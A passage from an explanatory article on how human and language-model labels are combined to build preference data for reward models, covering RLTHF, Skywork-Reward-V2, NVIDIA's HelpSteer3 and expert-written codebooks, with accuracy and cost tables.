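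| D | What should I call my cat? | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.2 | a person checks it if the budget allows |
| E | Is ibuprofen safe with a blood thinner? | 0.4 | 1.3 | −0.9 | a person checks it first |
| F | How do I boil an egg? | −1.8 | 1.4 | −3.2 | a program reverses it |

With thousands of pairs, the differences form a curve that drops steeply at first, flattens in the middle and drops steeply again at the end. The elbow is where the first drop levels off, and the knee is where the second one begins. Labels before the elbow are mostly right, and labels after the knee are wrong much more often. Both points are rough estimates. In the example, suppose the elbow is at a difference of 2.0 and the knee at 0.5.

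The reflection point is where the difference is the negative of the elbow's, here −2.0. The method automatically reverses the label of every pair below that point. This reverses the sign of the difference, so pair F moves from −3.2 to 3.2 and joins the pairs above the elbow. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model assigns the original verdict on pair F a probability of 4%.

People start at the reflection point and work upwards. They review pair E first, whose label has a 29% chance of being right, and then pair D, whose label has a 55% chance. Uncertainty sampling would start with pair D because its difference is closest to zero. But D's two answers are probably about equally good, so correcting its label would matter less.

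Before the first round, people also check a few pairs from the top of the ranking, less than 0.1% of the total. If they often disagree with the labels there, the team has to improve the language model's instructions before going on.

### Repeating human labels and leaving out doubtful ones

Human labels make up a small share of the training set, so the language model's remaining mistakes can outweigh them. Xu and colleagues use two controls to prevent this. The amplification ratio is the number of times each human-labelled pair appears in the training set, normally four. The back-off ratio sets how far above the knee to stop adding unchecked pairs. It starts at 60%, which leaves out many doubtful pairs, and falls to 10% in later rounds as the labels improve.

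The researchers tested the method on a random quarter of each of two public datasets. Anthropic's HH-RLHF has 161,000 pairs of chatbot answers, labeled for which answer is more helpful or less harmful. TL;DR has 93,000 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. In the HH-RLHF quarter, each round added about 1,600 human labels, or 4% of the pairs. Using four copies of each human-labeled pair raises their share of the training set to about 14%, and leaving out doubtful pairs raises it further.

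The next table shows what happened without these controls. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the reward model gives the better answer the higher score. GPT-4o mini supplied the first labels:

| | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| After five rounds without human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| After five rounds with human labels but neither control | 75.8% | 76.0% |
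| After five rounds with human labels and both controls | 87.7% | 83.7% |

By the fifth round, the human labels covered 20% of the quarter. Without the controls, they improved accuracy by only 0.1 points on HH-RLHF and 0.8 on TL;DR, compared with using no human labels. These gains are surprisingly small, because if half of the labels that people checked were wrong, correcting them would have made the quarter's labels ten points more accurate, which would normally help a reward model. The researchers' explanation is that the remaining wrong labels outweigh the corrections and make further mistakes harder to find.

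They switched off both controls at once, so the table doesn't show the effect of each one. In another test, they kept the back-off ratio at 60% but included each human label only once. The gains were smaller in the early rounds and larger in the later ones, so leaving out doubtful pairs probably matters more than repetition. Repeating each label eight times also did worse than repeating it four times.

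Collecting the human labels over several rounds instead of all at once improved accuracy by up to 4.2 points. Smaller batches gave no clear further benefit, and the researchers recommend about two rounds.

### What 6% of the labels achieved

With GPT-4o's labels as the starting point, accuracy rose from 74.7% to 89.6% on HH-RLHF after humans labelled 6% of the pairs, and from 78.8% to 88.0% on TL;DR after they labelled 7%. The reward models then relabelled the full datasets, and new reward models trained on those labels reached 91.8% on HH-RLHF and 89.6% on TL;DR.

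The 6% is a share of all 161,000 pairs, but the researchers worked on only a quarter of them, and human labels covered 24% of that quarter. The equivalent share for TL;DR is 28%. GPT-4o probably mislabelled about 25% of the HH-RLHF pairs, so the part the researchers worked on had roughly as many human labels as mistakes.

Working on a quarter of the data therefore cuts the human work by a factor of four, and labelling only some pairs within that quarter cuts it by roughly another factor of four. At a minute a pair, people would need about 160 hours to label 6% of HH-RLHF, compared with about 2,700 hours for all of it.

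Random selection did much worse with the same number of human labels. Xu and colleagues calculate that each human label improved accuracy 15.9 times as much with RLTHF as with random selection on HH-RLHF, and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. The HH-RLHF ratio implies that the random labels added only about one point there.

But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the ranking. The random labels replaced GPT-4o's, apparently without repetition or removal of doubtful pairs. In the earlier test without those steps, human labels chosen by the ranking also improved accuracy by only about one point. Random labels might have done much better with those steps, but the researchers don't report trying that. They also don't report training a reward model on the 9,660 human labels alone, though in the clinical-trial study a small expert-labelled set did better than a much larger crowd-labelled one.

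For a final test, they trained a small chatbot, Qwen2.5-3B, by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared its answers with those it gave before this training. The table shows how often the new answers won:

| Source of the labels | HH-RLHF | TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with human labels for random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
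| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Human labels for every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

RLTHF beats full human labelling by just over two points on each dataset. With 4,000 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.8 points, so the lead is probably not just due to chance in the choice of prompts. A second training run could still give a different gap.

### The simulated annotator

The human labels in these experiments came with the public datasets, and no annotators took part. Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original labels, then reversed every label that differed from the model's prediction, which was 25% of those in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They used the resulting labels as the correct answers in all their experiments.

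After this editing, every label matches that reward model's ranking. The "human" in the experiments was therefore equivalent to a reward model, and RLTHF trained other reward models to imitate it. This is much easier than learning from people, because a reward model always ranks the same pair the same way.

Real verdicts are less consistent. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowd workers about 63% of the time, and that OpenAI's labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If two people agree 73% of the time because each makes independent mistakes at the same rate, each is right about 84% of the time, so even a perfect model would match only about 84% of their labels. At 63% agreement, the limit is about 75%. With labels like these, a model could not reach 89.6% accuracy.

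Real annotators would also make mistakes on the pairs RLTHF sends them, which are among the hardest, and the method would repeat those mistakes in the training data. If people got 20% of a round's 1,600 labels wrong, the 320 mistakes would become 1,280 training examples. Xu and colleagues argue that the original annotators made errors because they had so much to label, and that a lighter workload would help. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

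### Better judgement or cleaner data

The editing explains part of the high score for full human labelling. With the original human labels, the chatbot's win rate was 51.0% on HH-RLHF and 59.4% on TL;DR, only slightly better than with GPT-4o's labels. Reversing labels raised these figures to 55.7% and 60.2% without any new human judgement.

RLTHF's further gain of about two points probably has a similar cause. Its final reward model was trained without the most doubtful pairs and then relabelled everything by one consistent standard. The researchers also credit the cleaner data. They could have tested this by cleaning the full human-labelled set in the same way and training on it. They would also have needed human readers to compare the chatbots, since a language model judged all the answers.

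The practice of reversing labels comes from Wang and colleagues. They trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order. For each pair, they averaged how much higher the models scored the chosen answer than the rejected one. The average was negative for about a quarter of the pairs. In one of these, someone had asked how to study efficiently for a test, and the chosen answer was "That's a tough one."

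They then ranked a separate set of pairs by the average difference and compared the labels with GPT-4's. The two agreed on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest differences, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. If GPT-4 is right, reversing the 500 lowest labels corrects 418 and makes 82 wrong, while reversing 500 labels near zero corrects 228 and makes 272 wrong. RLTHF's reflection point protects labels near zero during the rounds, but the edit to the human labels reversed every label with a difference below zero.

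Other researchers have found that reversing labels can do harm. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, compared 13 ways of cleaning preference data. They trained a chatbot on each cleaned dataset and used a separate reward model to score its answers, with higher scores being better:

| Dataset | No cleaning | Reversing pairs with low differences | Removing them | Removing pairs that most of six outside reward models dispute |
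|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 6.00 | 5.25 | 6.33 | 7.29 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.11 | 3.89 | 4.25 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 6.13 | 6.48 | 8.48 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 5.21 | 6.53 | 6.83 |

Reversing labels lowered the score on three of the four datasets, even though Yeh and Li reported the best result from reversing 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of them. Removing a good pair by mistake loses one example, but reversing it teaches the chatbot the opposite of what it should learn. The six outside reward models worked best on all four datasets, perhaps because they had not been trained on the labels they were checking.

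### Mistakes that the reward model learns

A reward model trained on a labeller's mistakes can reveal only those that conflict with the labeller's other verdicts. Suppose a language model always labels the longer answer as better, and this is correct in 70% of 40,000 pairs. The other 12,000 labels are wrong, but they follow the same rule as the correct ones. The reward model learns to reward length and gives the mislabelled pairs positive reward differences too, so they never reach the low end of the ranking and stay in the data, like other confident errors.

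The check at the top of the ranking would catch a bias this large. In a quarter of HH-RLHF, it covers at most 40 pairs, and about 12 of those would be wrong. But if the language model made systematic mistakes only on legal questions, and legal questions made up 3% of the top pairs, the check would include about one legal question.

GPT-4o's labels did become less accurate from the top of the ranking to the bottom, so many of its mistakes could be found this way. Repeated rounds can also help. If people correct a few pairs in which the longer answer was worse, the next reward model may put less weight on length and rank similar mistakes lower, but at least some of these mistakes have to reach people first. A random check of pairs above the elbow, like the audit of the Thai retinal photographs, would show how many mistakes remain there.

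In *CoAct*, Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026) look for confident mistakes more directly. A model writes eight solutions to a mathematics or physics question. CoAct labels a solution with the most common final answer as better than one with the least common. If the eight answers vary a lot, an expert labeller checks the pair. Where the answers mostly agree, the expert checks only the questions least similar to those the model has already answered correctly, as measured by closeness in the model's internal representation.

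In the fourth round, 83% to 87% of the labels chosen by this distance were wrong. When the questions with the least agreement were chosen from the same set, 70% to 74% of their labels were wrong.

After four rounds with 300 expert labels each, a Llama model solved 43.6% of a set of primary-school problems, compared with 34.6% when the expert labelled random pairs. Most of this gain came from also training on the model's own labels and on new questions it had written. Without those, it solved 36.4%, and on harder mathematics problems it did no better than with random selection. GPT-5 supplied the expert labels and had access to the correct answers, so this experiment didn't involve people either.

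### Does choosing pairs beat random selection?

RLTHF starts with a label on every pair and selects which labels to check, while other methods select which answers to compare. The largest reported saving comes from *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), in which Google DeepMind researchers used fewer than 20,000 labels to match a chatbot trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. They simulated human choices with a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

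Their chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and 100 small networks predicted which answer in each pair a person would choose. The researchers requested a label for the pair on which the predictions varied most. For one prompt that asked whether a comment was positive or negative, a choice between "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." would teach the system almost nothing, but a choice between "positive" and "Neutral." would be useful.

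Part of the saving came from updating the chatbot continuously as labels arrived. Even with continuous updates, choosing pairs by uncertainty worked better than choosing them at random. The paper also projects a thousandfold saving, but only by extrapolating to a million labels.

Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found no consistent gain in a similar setting, where chatbots were also updated on their own fresh answers, with other models as judges. Their method picked the prompts on which the chatbot was most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest reward differences. Win rates were no better than with random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long. The method did keep some runs of a weak model, Gemma-2B, from losing much of their general ability. The researchers suggest that a modern chatbot's own answers are varied enough for random pairs to work well.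 They tested only one selection method, on models with at most 7 billion parameters.

The method of choosing pairs can matter a great deal. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt and compared ways of picking two answers for a language model to judge. Training a chatbot on random pairs raised its average test score by 0.046. Three established methods, which look for uncertain pairs or for the best answers, raised it by only 0.016 to 0.023. Two of these methods often paired two strong answers, which differed too little to teach the chatbot much.

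Two new methods that select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality raised the score by 0.120 and 0.127. The chatbot did better with 5,000 to 10,000 of these pairs than with 60,000 random ones. The advantage over random pairs was much smaller for training reward models. A language model can usually label a pair with a large gap correctly, so the best pairs for training a chatbot may also be the ones that least need human labeling.

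*ActiveDPO* (2025) gives a reason for caution about large gaps. Once a reward model is accurate, it already gets most pairs with large gaps right and learns little from them. Which pairs work best also depends on the model being trained. Of three sets of pairs, the one that worked best for one model worked worst for another, so expert labels chosen for one chatbot may be less useful for its successor.

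Tests with real human verdicts are less encouraging. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) used existing crowd labels for simulated control tasks, and apparently none of its selection methods did better than random selection. None of the resulting models predicted the crowd's preferences well. These tasks don't involve text, but inconsistent verdicts could cause the same problem with chatbot answers.

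*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a project in which people verified pairs while the work was under way. The project tested the current reward model on the verified pairs, then looked for new pairs similar to those the model had got wrong. Because this search relied on similarity to known mistakes, it could find systematic mistakes that the model was confident about, which a ranking by reward difference would miss.

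## Forty million preference pairs checked from a small human-verified set

The Skywork researchers searched for similar pairs in a much larger collection than RLTHF's. They gathered 40 million preference pairs, called SynPref-40M, from more than 40 public sources. Each pair already had a label, nearly always from a language model or another automatic method. They kept 26 million pairs and used them to train eight reward models, which share the paper's name, *Skywork-Reward-V2*.

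The researchers first tried writing new answers to the collected prompts but couldn't afford to do it at this scale. The public labels were also of little use unchecked, since adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a good starting set hardly improved the reward model. Annotators therefore verified a small part of the collection as the project went along, and the researchers used those labels to check the rest.

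### Gold and silver labels

The first stage collected about a million preference pairs over eight rounds. A gold label is one that a person has verified, and a silver label comes from language models given similar gold pairs as examples.

Before anyone judged a pair, a language model wrote notes on the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer should contain and how to judge that particular pair. People checked the notes on 500 pairs. They agreed with the task type in 96% of cases and with the objectivity label in 87%, and they rated the judging instructions 4.0 out of 5 on average.

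The team started from about 80,000 pairs in an earlier Skywork dataset. Each round then went like this:

1. Train a reward model on the silver pairs, and keep the version that agrees best with the gold labels.
2. Test that version on every gold pair. For each one that it gets wrong or is unsure about, fetch similar pairs from the unchecked pool.
3. Have several language models judge the fetched pairs, with similar gold pairs in the prompt as examples. Each model answers several times, and the researchers combine the verdicts.
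4. Add the new human labels to the gold set and the new model labels to the silver set.

The researchers used the gold set to validate the reward model in step 1, find its errors in step 2 and supply examples in step 3. The gold examples influence the silver labels of similar pairs, and the reward model learns from those labels, so it probably scores better on the gold set than it would on unfamiliar pairs. The researchers kept a separate human-labelled set for checking each round, and their published scores come from outside benchmarks.

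### How many similar pairs to fetch

The number of pairs fetched in step 2 depends on p, the probability that the reward model gives to the human verdict under the Bradley-Terry formula. The rule is:

k = 8 if p ≤ 0.5
k = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, if p > 0.5

Here are three cases:

| p | Reward model's verdict | Calculation | Similar pairs fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | wrong | maximum | 8 |
| 0.6 | right, but unsure | 8 × 0.4 = 3.2 | 4 |
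| 0.9 | right and fairly sure | 8 × 0.1 = 0.8 | 1 |

Suppose the gold set has 1,000 pairs, and p is 0.9 for 700 of them, 0.6 for 200 and 0.4 for 100. The rule fetches 700 + 800 + 800 = 2,300 pairs if none of them overlap. The reward model gets 10% of the gold set wrong, but about 35% of the new pairs resemble those mistakes.

Unlike uncertainty sampling, this rule also fetches eight pairs when p is 0.02 and the reward model gives the wrong answer a very high probability. But it can only follow up mistakes that appear in at least one gold pair, so it misses errors on tax law if no gold pair covers that subject.

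The gold set also has few pairs where the better answer is a matter of taste. Annotators prioritized objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded pairs when they couldn't tell which answer was better. This selection makes the gold labels more reliable, but it also means nobody can use them to estimate how many of the 40 million labels are wrong.

### Filtering the other 39 million

In the second stage, models filtered the rest of the collection without human labelling. The best reward model from the first stage scored each pair. If the model gave the existing label a probability above 0.5, the label could stay. Otherwise, language models judged the pair again with gold examples in the prompt.

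A threshold of 0.5 is lenient, because a wrong label passes whenever the reward model makes the same mistake. The researchers therefore trained a second reward model on the gold pairs alone. They kept a pair only if its label agreed with this model and with either the first reward model or the language models. About 5 million pairs passed without needing notes or new labels.

To test the filter, people judged random samples of the pairs it kept and of those whose labels it reversed:

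| Reward models in the filter | People agreed with the kept labels | People agreed with the reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Two older Skywork models | 71% | 60% |
| Best model from the first stage | 78% | 79% |
| Gold model | 84% | 88% |
| Best model and gold model | 86% | 92% |

Like the audit of the Thai retinal photographs, this check can reveal errors that the models share. If the 86% agreement rate holds for all 26 million pairs, people would disagree with about 3.6 million of the labels, although some of those disagreements would be about taste. The gold model alone did nearly as well as the two models together.

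The last column may also explain why reversing labels helped here, although Yeh and Li found that it usually made chatbots worse. Reversing 100 labels would correct 60 and spoil 40 with the two older models, but correct 92 and spoil 8 with the final filter. Adding reversed pairs to the training data raised an experimental 8-billion-parameter reward model's average on seven benchmarks from 85.8 to 88.6. The best earlier open model, almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8.

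### What the human labels added

The researchers tested each part of the method by adding a batch of new pairs to the starting set and training a reward model on the result. Model-only labelling raised the average score by 0.1 points, which could easily be chance. Human labelling raised it by 2.3 points over the starting model. Giving the language models similar gold pairs as examples added 0.9 points over plain model labelling. If these gains are comparable, the gold examples gave somewhat less than half the benefit of human labelling, at the per-pair price of model labelling.

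This experiment covers only the first round, because repeating all eight for each variant would have taken too long. *Skywork-Reward-V2* does include one comparison over all eight rounds, in which the researchers filtered the same pairs with only the current reward model and language models, without gold examples:

| | No filtering | Models only | With human guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting set | 70.0 | 71.0 | 71.0 |
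| Round 1 | 70.5 | 71.5 | 74.0 |
| Round 4 | 71.0 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| Round 8 | 72.2 | 74.2 | 79.0 |

By the last round, the version with human guidance scored 4.8 points higher than the models-only version. When both versions also learned from reversed labels, the gap was 8.5 points (83.0 against 74.5). The human labels may contribute more than these gaps show, because the gold set was also used to help find pairs and select reward models for the models-only version.

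Stronger judges could shrink the gap, so a team starting now with current models might gain more than 0.1 points from model-only labelling. The judges in the early rounds included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and several smaller open models. The team later replaced the weaker ones and added models that could search the web. All the judges the team had used, combined into one, averaged 86.0 on the seven benchmarks, about the same as the 8-billion-parameter reward model.

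### Quick judgements and full verification

The researchers also tested directly how much the depth of a human label matters. The same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs in three different ways, and each set then went into training a reward model:

| What the annotators had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new pairs (starting model) | 71.0 | |
| The conversation and the two answers | 71.4 | 0.4 |
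| The same, plus the notes on each pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| The same, plus search, language models and code execution | 74.2 | 3.2 |

On the question about ibuprofen and a blood thinner, an annotator in a hurry may prefer the reassuring answer because it is clear and friendly. She might learn from the notes that a good answer has to cover the risk of bleeding. With full verification, she also looks up whether the risk is real. The Skywork protocol required annotators to run a search for every factual claim that needed checking. For code, they had a language model run the program.

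The smallest gain, 0.4 points from quick judgements, may not be real. Before the test, the researchers trained a reward model on each of the three sets, and the scores already differed by up to 0.6 points. The 3.2-point gain from full verification is well outside that range, though human labelling gained only 2.3 points in the other experiment.

Part of the 3.2 points may come from the language models the annotators consulted. They could use the GPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek models of the time, as long as they made the final decision themselves. For objective questions, language models also checked the answers in batches beforehand, so the annotator often started from a model's verdict. The experiment added search, language models and code execution at once, so the results don't show how much each contributed.

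In a separate check, the researchers labelled the gold pairs again by several methods and counted how often the new labels matched the old ones:

| Method | Objective pairs | Subjective pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without language models | 81% | 76% |
| Language models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar gold pairs as examples | 93% | 84% |

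On objective questions, where annotators often lacked the specialist knowledge, people without language models did only six points better than language models alone. Their advantage was clearer on subjective questions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people working without language models, because the original annotators had used language models to produce the gold labels. An expert who correctly disagreed with those models would be marked wrong.

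### What the checking cost

Fewer than 20 trained annotators did the work over about nine months. Some of the paper's authors also labelled pairs, without pay, to speed things up. Each pair took between 10 seconds and 5 minutes and cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70. The team produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week.

Over 39 weeks, that rate gives 78,000 to 117,000 labels, far below the paper's upper limit of 500,000. At the stated prices, they would have cost about $8,000 to $82,000, and 500,000 labels could have cost up to $350,000. These estimates are rough without an exact label count or an average time per pair. Even $350,000 is little more than one cent for each of the 26 million pairs kept, before the cost of running the models.

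The test of depth does not give separate times or costs for its three methods. If full verification takes ten times as long as a quick judgement, the same money would buy ten times as many quick labels, and the researchers did not test whether those would have done as well. The small gain from quick labels suggests they are poor value, but the test does not show how the methods compare on equal budgets.

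For teams that want to copy the method, the paper gives a cost formula:

B ≈ c_H × gold pairs + c_L1 × silver pairs + c_L2 × filtered pairs

Here B is the total budget, and the three costs are for one human label, one guided model label and one pair in the automatic filter. The worked example assumes costs of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01 and a budget of $50,000. The proposed split is $25,000 for 50,000 gold pairs and $25,000 for 500,000 silver pairs plus several million filtered ones. But the silver pairs alone would use up the second $25,000. Dividing that $25,000 equally would pay for 250,000 silver pairs and 1.25 million filtered ones.

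The price of a gold label also depends heavily on who provides it. Mercor's stated average is $90 an hour, and at that rate $0.50 buys 20 seconds of work. A professional who spent five minutes on each pair would cost $7.50 a pair, or $375,000 for 50,000 pairs.

### Specialists for every pair

NVIDIA chose a very different design, with far fewer pairs and several human judgements on every one. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, collected 40,476 pairs and assigned annotators by subject:

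| Subset | Pairs | Requirement for annotators | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | no specialist background | 0.896 |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) | 4,918 | a degree in a relevant subject | 0.894 |
| Code | 8,857 | work experience in software engineering | 0.897 |
| Languages other than English | 8,063 | fluency in the language | 0.857 |

More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions took part. Scale AI recruited them for the first three subsets, and Translated, a translation company, for the fourth. The prompts came from real conversations with chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the answers.

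Three to five people independently judged each pair on a scale from "much better" for one answer to "much better" for the other, and gave a short reason. They could search the web but, unlike Skywork's annotators, could not use language models. NVIDIA relied on people partly because OpenAI's terms can restrict the commercial use of data labelled by GPT-4, and it wanted to release a dataset that anyone could use.

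Judgements ran from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed best and averaged them. If four people gave 2, 2, 1 and −3, they dropped the −3 and rounded the average of the rest, 1.67, to 2. They discarded a pair if its three closest judgements were more than two points apart or if anyone had called both answers invalid.

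The kappa values are very high for preference data, but Wang and colleagues calculated them after this filtering and attribute part of the agreement to it. The values therefore describe only the labels that were kept, and can't show how often two engineers disagreed about the same code.

The project assigned work by subject, but annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. It therefore did not need the doctors and lawyers whom AI companies now recruit.

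### What the specialists' labels were worth

The NVIDIA researchers trained 70-billion-parameter reward models on different parts of the dataset. They tested them on RM-Bench, which includes wrong answers that look more polished than the right ones, and JudgeBench, which consists of difficult questions with correct and incorrect answers:

| Training data | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| General, STEM and code | 79.9 | 73.7 |
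| Other languages only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| All four subsets | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| General only | 77.1 | 69.7 |
| STEM only | 78.4 | 68.9 |
| Code only | 73.5 | 72.0 |
| Skywork's earlier dataset | 73.6 | 64.9 |

The paper's two headline scores, 82.4 and 73.7, belong to two different models. A model trained on the full dataset scored lower on both tests than the better of those two. Training on the 4,918 STEM pairs alone worked as well as training on the full dataset, with about an eighth of the labels.

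A model trained only on the STEM subset judged code better than one trained only on the code subset, which engineers had labeled. On JudgeBench's coding questions, the STEM model scored 66.7 and the code model 54.8. That test has only around 42 such questions, judging by scores that move in steps of about 2.4 points, but the STEM model also did three points better on the code in RM-Bench. The researchers attribute this to their instructions, which told engineers to value clear comments and good style, while both benchmarks count only whether the code works. If so, the engineers may have followed the instructions well and still supplied the wrong labels for these tests.

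Nobody had generalists label the same code or science questions, so the value of hiring specialists remains unknown. The subsets also differ in their prompts and in the companies that managed the annotators. Scale AI's annotators tended to give strong verdicts, while Translated's tended to give mild ones. The model trained on Translated's labels chose a short correct answer over a long wrong one 78% of the time, compared with 60% for the English model. The languages, the prompts or the labelling habits could explain this gap.

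Benchmark scores were also a poor guide to a reward model's usefulness. The researchers used each model to train the same chatbot and tested the results on Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests. The chatbot's score rose from 62.4 to 87.0 with the English reward model, but only to 69.8 with the multilingual one, which had done better on RM-Bench. An older NVIDIA reward model that scored only 70.7 on RM-Bench raised it to 80.7.

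### Which design does better

Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model scored 92.8 on RM-Bench and 80.0 on JudgeBench, the two benchmarks that both teams used. Both scores are higher than those of NVIDIA's much larger models, but Skywork's model was trained on about 640 times as many pairs. The Skywork collection may also include NVIDIA's dataset, because it draws on public sources and uses the human-labelled ones in its first stage.

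The Skywork team used its own training method to train a reward model on HelpSteer3 alone. This model averaged 68.2 on the seven benchmarks, while one trained on all the popular public datasets combined averaged 68.9. HelpSteer3's 40,000 careful labels therefore produced nearly the same score as a far larger unfiltered collection, though both scores are well below the 85.8 from the 26 million filtered pairs.

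The two projects may have needed similar amounts of human work. At three to five judgements per pair, NVIDIA's published pairs took 121,000 to 202,000 judgements, and Skywork's took probably around 100,000, based on its weekly rate. Each NVIDIA judgement probably took much longer, because the annotators also rated both answers on five qualities and justified each helpfulness rating in writing. NVIDIA hasn't published what it paid. A fair comparison would give both designs the same pairs, base model and budget.

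Three studies from late 2026 address closely related questions but do not settle this one. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) trains a reward model on a combination of HelpSteer3, Skywork's earlier 80,000 pairs and two other sources. A language model evaluates every pair, and the researchers discard those where it disagrees with the existing label. The model therefore checks specialists' labels, the reverse of Skywork's first stage.

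*High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) starts with 155,577 pairs that people had labelled on a public chatbot-comparison site. A language model relabelled them and agreed with the human label on 68%. The researchers made two mixtures of the labels, one with 45,000 human and 110,000 model labels and another with 77,000 of each. The human labels are ordinary users' votes, so the comparison doesn't cover specialists' labels or verified gold labels.

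*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) compares the two kinds of preference data at fixed budgets. Synthetic data gave high win rates for a small fraction of the cost of human data, but adding more soon stopped helping, and human data could reach higher win rates. The study used small models, including an 8-billion-parameter model that wrote the synthetic data, so synthetic data from a stronger model might reach higher win rates than it did here. The study mixed the two kinds in proportion to the money spent on each, and leaves open whether a small, targeted human set would work as well for less money.

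## Experts who write the criteria that others apply

For NVIDIA's tests, its engineers may have labelled code badly because their instructions were to value good style. Instructions affect every label that people or models produce with them, so a team can have its experts write the instructions instead of the labels. These can be a codebook, which defines each label and explains how to treat difficult cases, or a rubric, which lists the criteria for grading an answer. Models or non-experts then apply it to as many items as the team likes. A language model wrote Skywork's notes, which gave similar guidance for each pair.

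### What an expert hour buys

Suppose a team has 100 hours of an expert's time. She takes two minutes to label a comment and is always right. A language model with a rough codebook gets 70% of comments right, and its labels cost almost nothing.

If the expert labels random comments for all 100 hours, she gets through 3,000, and the model labels the rest. If she first spends 40 hours improving the codebook, she has time for only 1,800. The last column shows how accurate the model must become for those 40 hours to pay off:

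| Comments in the project | Correct labels if she only labels | Model accuracy needed with the better codebook |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 4,400 | 81.3% |
| 20,000 | 14,900 | 72.0% |
| 100,000 | 70,900 | 70.4% |

The 1,200 labels she gives up would have corrected about 360 of the model's mistakes, whatever the size of the project. A better codebook prevents more mistakes as the project grows, so with 100,000 comments, raising the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point would make up for the lost labels. But 40 hours of rewriting may not improve the model's labels at all.

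### Letting models' disagreements choose the cases

In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of revising a codebook for transcripts of online mathematics tutoring. The task was to label each tutor remark with one of 29 teaching moves, such as giving a hint, or with "none".

Two experts, both experienced mathematics teachers with doctorates, had already developed a codebook over six months. Each week they labelled new transcripts separately, discussed their differences and revised the rules. The researchers kept the first version of the codebook, from January 2026, and the final one, from July. The 4,032 labels the experts agreed on between those versions became the reference standard.

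Six language models from six companies then used the January codebook to label 6,595 other remarks. The researchers measured the models' disagreement on each remark as:

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n

Here p_c is the share of models that chose label c, and n is the number of models. D is 0 if all six models agree and 1 if they all choose different labels. If three models choose one label, two choose another and one chooses a third, D is 0.56. A high value may mean that the codebook has no clear rule for such a remark.

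The experts gave their input on the disagreements in three ways, and each time GPT-5.6 Sol did the rewriting:

- **Checking edits.** The model rewrote codebook entries, and the experts accepted, rejected or changed its edits.
- **Answering questions.** The model turned recurring disagreements into questions, such as how to tell two similar labels apart. Each expert answered 36.
- **Labelling with reasons.** Each expert labelled 60 disputed remarks and explained every choice, without seeing the models' labels. The researchers had picked these remarks to cover as many competing labels as possible.

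The six models then labelled the 4,032 test remarks with each codebook. The ranges cover different ways of building a codebook from the same expert input:

| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| January version | – | 53.4% |
| Model's edits alone | none | 53.1% |
| Model's edits, checked by experts | 53 minutes | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts' answers to questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
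| Experts' labels with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| July version, written by the experts alone | about 300 hours on the whole project | 57.8% |

Checking the model's edits was a poor use of expert time. The model had to guess how to settle each dispute, and the experts saw only its proposed wording. Labelling with reasons helped most on the ten labels the models disagreed about most. The F1 score for these labels rose from 0.30 to 0.57, compared with 0.43 for the July codebook.

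A gain of 11.5 points for under six hours of expert work would be worthwhile even with the 5,000 comments in the earlier example. But the experts started these tasks only after finishing the July codebook, so their explanations drew on about 300 hours of earlier work by each expert. The study therefore doesn't show that a few hours of expert work can replace six months of it. It does suggest that the July codebook left out much of what the experts had learned, or put it in a form that suits people better than models.

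The July version may also have been at a disadvantage because the experts didn't update their agreed labels when they later changed the rules. No experts explained their labels for randomly chosen remarks, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from choosing disputed remarks.

### What disagreement can and can't find

He and colleagues had some evidence that disagreement was a useful signal, because in a separate test on 825 remarks, the majority label of three models was less accurate when the models disagreed more. The models had to come from different companies because one model's answers hardly changed when it was asked to imitate each of the two experts, with a kappa of 0.68 to 0.90 between versions. Different models imitating the same expert agreed less, with a kappa of 0.48 to 0.64.

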